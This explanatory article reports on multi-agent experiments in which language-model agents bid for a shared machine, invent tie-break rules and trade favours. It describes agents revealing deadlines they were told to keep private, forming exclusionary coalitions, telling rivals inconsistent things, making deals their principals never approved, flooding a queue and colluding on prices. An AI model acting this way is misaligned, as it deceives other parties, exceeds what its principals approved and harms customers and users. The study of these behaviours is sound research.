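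The most common tie-break was shortest job first. In one round, four agents bid 200 credits each for 60, 120, 120 and 240 seconds, and a fifth bid 130 credits for 30 seconds. One agent proposed ranking by price and then by length, which put the 30-second job last. The table shows the five agents' total waiting time under different orders.

| Order | Total waiting time |
|---|---|
| By price, longest of the tied jobs first | 1,620 seconds |
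| By price, shortest of the tied jobs first | 1,080 seconds |
| Shortest job first, whatever the price | 660 seconds |

The tie-break saves 540 seconds compared with the worst order. Ignoring the bids would save another 420 seconds, because the 30-second job would no longer wait behind 540 seconds of other work. That would be better for the group unless the job's low bid meant it mattered much less.

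Agents also made exceptions to the price rule. In a run with Z.ai's model GLM-5.3, one agent had less than 400 seconds left and needed the machine for 120. The highest bidder wanted it for 300 seconds and had nearly 1,400 left. Together the two jobs would take 420 seconds, so the urgent job would not finish in time if the highest bidder went first. Other agents proposed letting the urgent job go first, which would make the highest bidder wait 120 seconds, and cited a similar exception from seven rounds earlier.

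This exception depended on the agents' remaining time, which their prompts told them to keep private. In several published exchanges, they disclosed it anyway to get a better place. The other agents couldn't check these claims, so an agent could gain by describing every deadline as urgent.

Later in a run with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, two rules the agents had made clashed. The agents had agreed to break ties in favour of the shorter job, then the nearer deadline. Two agents then bid 1,000 credits each.

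| | Time needed | Time left | Usable time if it goes first | Usable time if it goes second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 66 | 150 seconds | 152 seconds | 150 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Agent 67 | 120 seconds | 225 seconds | 120 seconds | 75 seconds |

Agent 66 asked for an exception to the rule because it and agent 67 would have 225 usable seconds between them if agent 66 went first, and only 152 if it went second. It said 32 seconds was too short for its own work, while agent 67 could use 75. Agent 67 replied that it had lost an earlier tie to agent 66 under the same rule. "A convention that only binds when it favors you isn't a convention," it wrote. Two agents that didn't need the machine in that round also backed the shorter job.

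Following the group's fixed rule could waste 73 seconds of machine time, but reopening it whenever an exception would help would mean arguing over every tie again. Being able to change bids mid-round seems to have made the agents rely more on rules. The share of rounds in which they made or cited a rule rose from 33% in the first task to 73% in the third when they could change bids, but fell from 48% to 37% when bids were fixed. The researchers suggest that agents turned to rules because repeated haggling took effort and gained them little.

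### Favours that an agent has to remember

Some agents took turns going first. In another run with GLM-5.3, one agent gave up first place in exchange for support the next time the two were exactly tied. When both later bid 350 credits for 240 seconds, the agent that owed the favour ranked the other first, although this meant waiting up to 240 seconds itself. They described the arrangement as a standing alternation, and it resembled A and B's rotation on their shared machine.

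*SCARCE* covers more than 1,500 trajectories (records of agents at work) from eight models. Three AI judges classified what happened in each round. The table shows how often some of the behaviours occurred in the first task. A round can count in more than one column. A coalition here is an explicit agreement to cooperate in future rounds.

| Model | Reciprocity | Forming coalitions | Concern for reputation | Shortest job first |
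|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19% | 14% | 30% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 10% | 10% | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 27% | 6% | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 16% | 1% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

All eight models used simple scheduling rules, but only the four recent, larger ones regularly traded favours or formed coalitions. GPT-5.6 Luna did neither, even with extra reasoning. The researchers couldn't say what produced the behaviour. Kimi K3 is much larger than Kimi K2.6, but the two GLM models are about the same size, and both are smaller than Kimi K2.6.

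The clearest result comes from a test of memory on GLM-5.3. With memory of earlier rounds, the agents showed reciprocity in 18% of rounds and formed coalitions in 27%. Without it, they did neither, and loyalty to a coalition and concern for reputation each fell from 6% to zero. An agent that forgets every round can't return a favour or punish a broken promise, so it lacks the condition that kept Shasta County's ranchers cooperating. An operator who changes what agents remember, perhaps only to save money, may therefore also change how they share a machine.

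Agents have also invented conventions outside such experiments. *SCARCE* reports that during a recent incident at OpenAI, agents used the labels HOLD and VETO to manage shared artifacts.

### Deals at someone else's expense

Some agents also formed exclusionary coalitions, in which an agent favoured its partner over others whose requests were just as strong. These appeared in 6% of rounds with GLM-5.2, 3% with Kimi K3 and 2% with Claude Opus 5. An outsider can offer more credits and still lose if enough agents rank their partners first. In less than 1% of rounds with GLM-5.2, an agent told other agents inconsistent things to keep them from working together.

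Cooperation and collusion can be hard to tell apart. Two agents that take turns at the front of the queue act much like companies that rotate the winning bid for public contracts. Nobody profits from low bids here, because the credits only allocate time. But bids are supposed to show how much each agent needs the machine, and they become a less reliable measure of that once two agents have agreed in advance who goes first.

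If only advanced models can join these coalitions, people who use cheaper agents may wait longer without knowing why. This is a guess, because *SCARCE* didn't test mixed groups. It also didn't include newcomers, who would start with no favours owed to them.

The arrangements often broke down. As a run went on, agents competed more on price and relied less on favours. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits with GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 with Kimi K3.

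The experiment's design may have contributed to these bidding wars. After each task, every agent wrote a report on its mistakes, and the reports encouraged agents to drop strategies that hadn't completed the task. No agent completed its first task, so even a fair and useful deal could look like a failure. One GLM-5.2 agent blamed "rotation deals and late positions" for ruining its previous task, in which it had waited more than 1,000 seconds and passed none of the tests.

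A larger budget gave an agent a temporary advantage with GLM-5.3 and a lasting one with GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers gave one agent 1,500 credits instead of 1,000. With GLM-5.3, that agent came first in 45% of the rounds it took part in while it still had most of its credits, but in only 11% once they were nearly gone. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 84% and 53%.

Agents also made commitments that their principals had never approved. An agent that gives up its place to repay a favour uses its principal's time on a deal the principal doesn't know about. The agents that gave up their users' chosen languages also made deals without their users' knowledge. Some agents stopped competing once they thought they couldn't finish. When the researchers gave agents different deadlines, those with little time left bid an average of 131 credits in the second task, against 39 for the others. In the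 third task, they bid 70 against 225. Dropping out frees the machine for agents that can use it better, but a principal might have preferred a partly working program.

### Whether the invented rules help

The study did not establish whether these rules make the group better or worse off overall. The researchers say they would need to relate the rules to missed deadlines, task progress and each agent's share of machine time, and compare the results with those of a central scheduler.

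The published figures don't suggest that trading favours made access much fairer, though the evidence is weak because the models differ in many other ways. If five agents shared first place equally, each would get it 20% of the time. The agent that won most often got it 25% of the time with GLM-5.3, 28% with Kimi K3 and 27% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 agents traded favours, and the Luna agents didn't.

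The experiment also didn't count the time agents spent negotiating, because the researchers stopped the clock during talks. With GLM-5.3, agents exchanged private messages in 62% of rounds in the first task, compared with 13% for Luna. When the researchers left the clock running, agents sometimes avoided negotiating because it used up working time. They then fell back on the scheduler's default order, which could leave some of them waiting too long. In real use, time spent talking would normally count, so agents might develop fewer rules of this kind.

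### Flooded queues and fixed prices

Without any way to coordinate, agents can do far worse. In one Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, about 20,500 for each of the 117 jobs the system accepted.

Each agent had a reason to ask more often. An agent that asks 30 times a second is far more likely to get the next free place than agents that ask once a second. But when they all do this, their relative chances are the same as before and the system has to handle 30 times as many requests. The departments that lobbied for an empty office wasted effort in the same way.

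The agents' similarity makes this worse. Copies of one model tend to respond alike, as the coding agents that all fixed the same bug did, whereas some people facing a crowded queue might wait and others give up. Thirty agents that act on the same idea can overload the machine they share.

Agents that can communicate don't always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their scores.

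Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on practices and protocols. For a crowded queue, they could simply agree to a limit of one request a minute. Whether agents would use a forum this way depends on their instructions and on the model's tendency to cooperate.

A private channel can also help agents cooperate against everyone else. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which each bought wholesale for 10, and told each to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. Suppose four of them charge 14 and share 100 customers equally, so each earns 100. If one cuts its price to 13.99 and gets all the customers, it earns 399, and the others have to cut theirs too.

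When the agents had a private channel, they used it to collude. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. This norm worked for the sellers because it ended a costly conflict between them, but it came at their customers' expense. Removing every direct channel didn't restore competition, because the agents watched a public board of listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.
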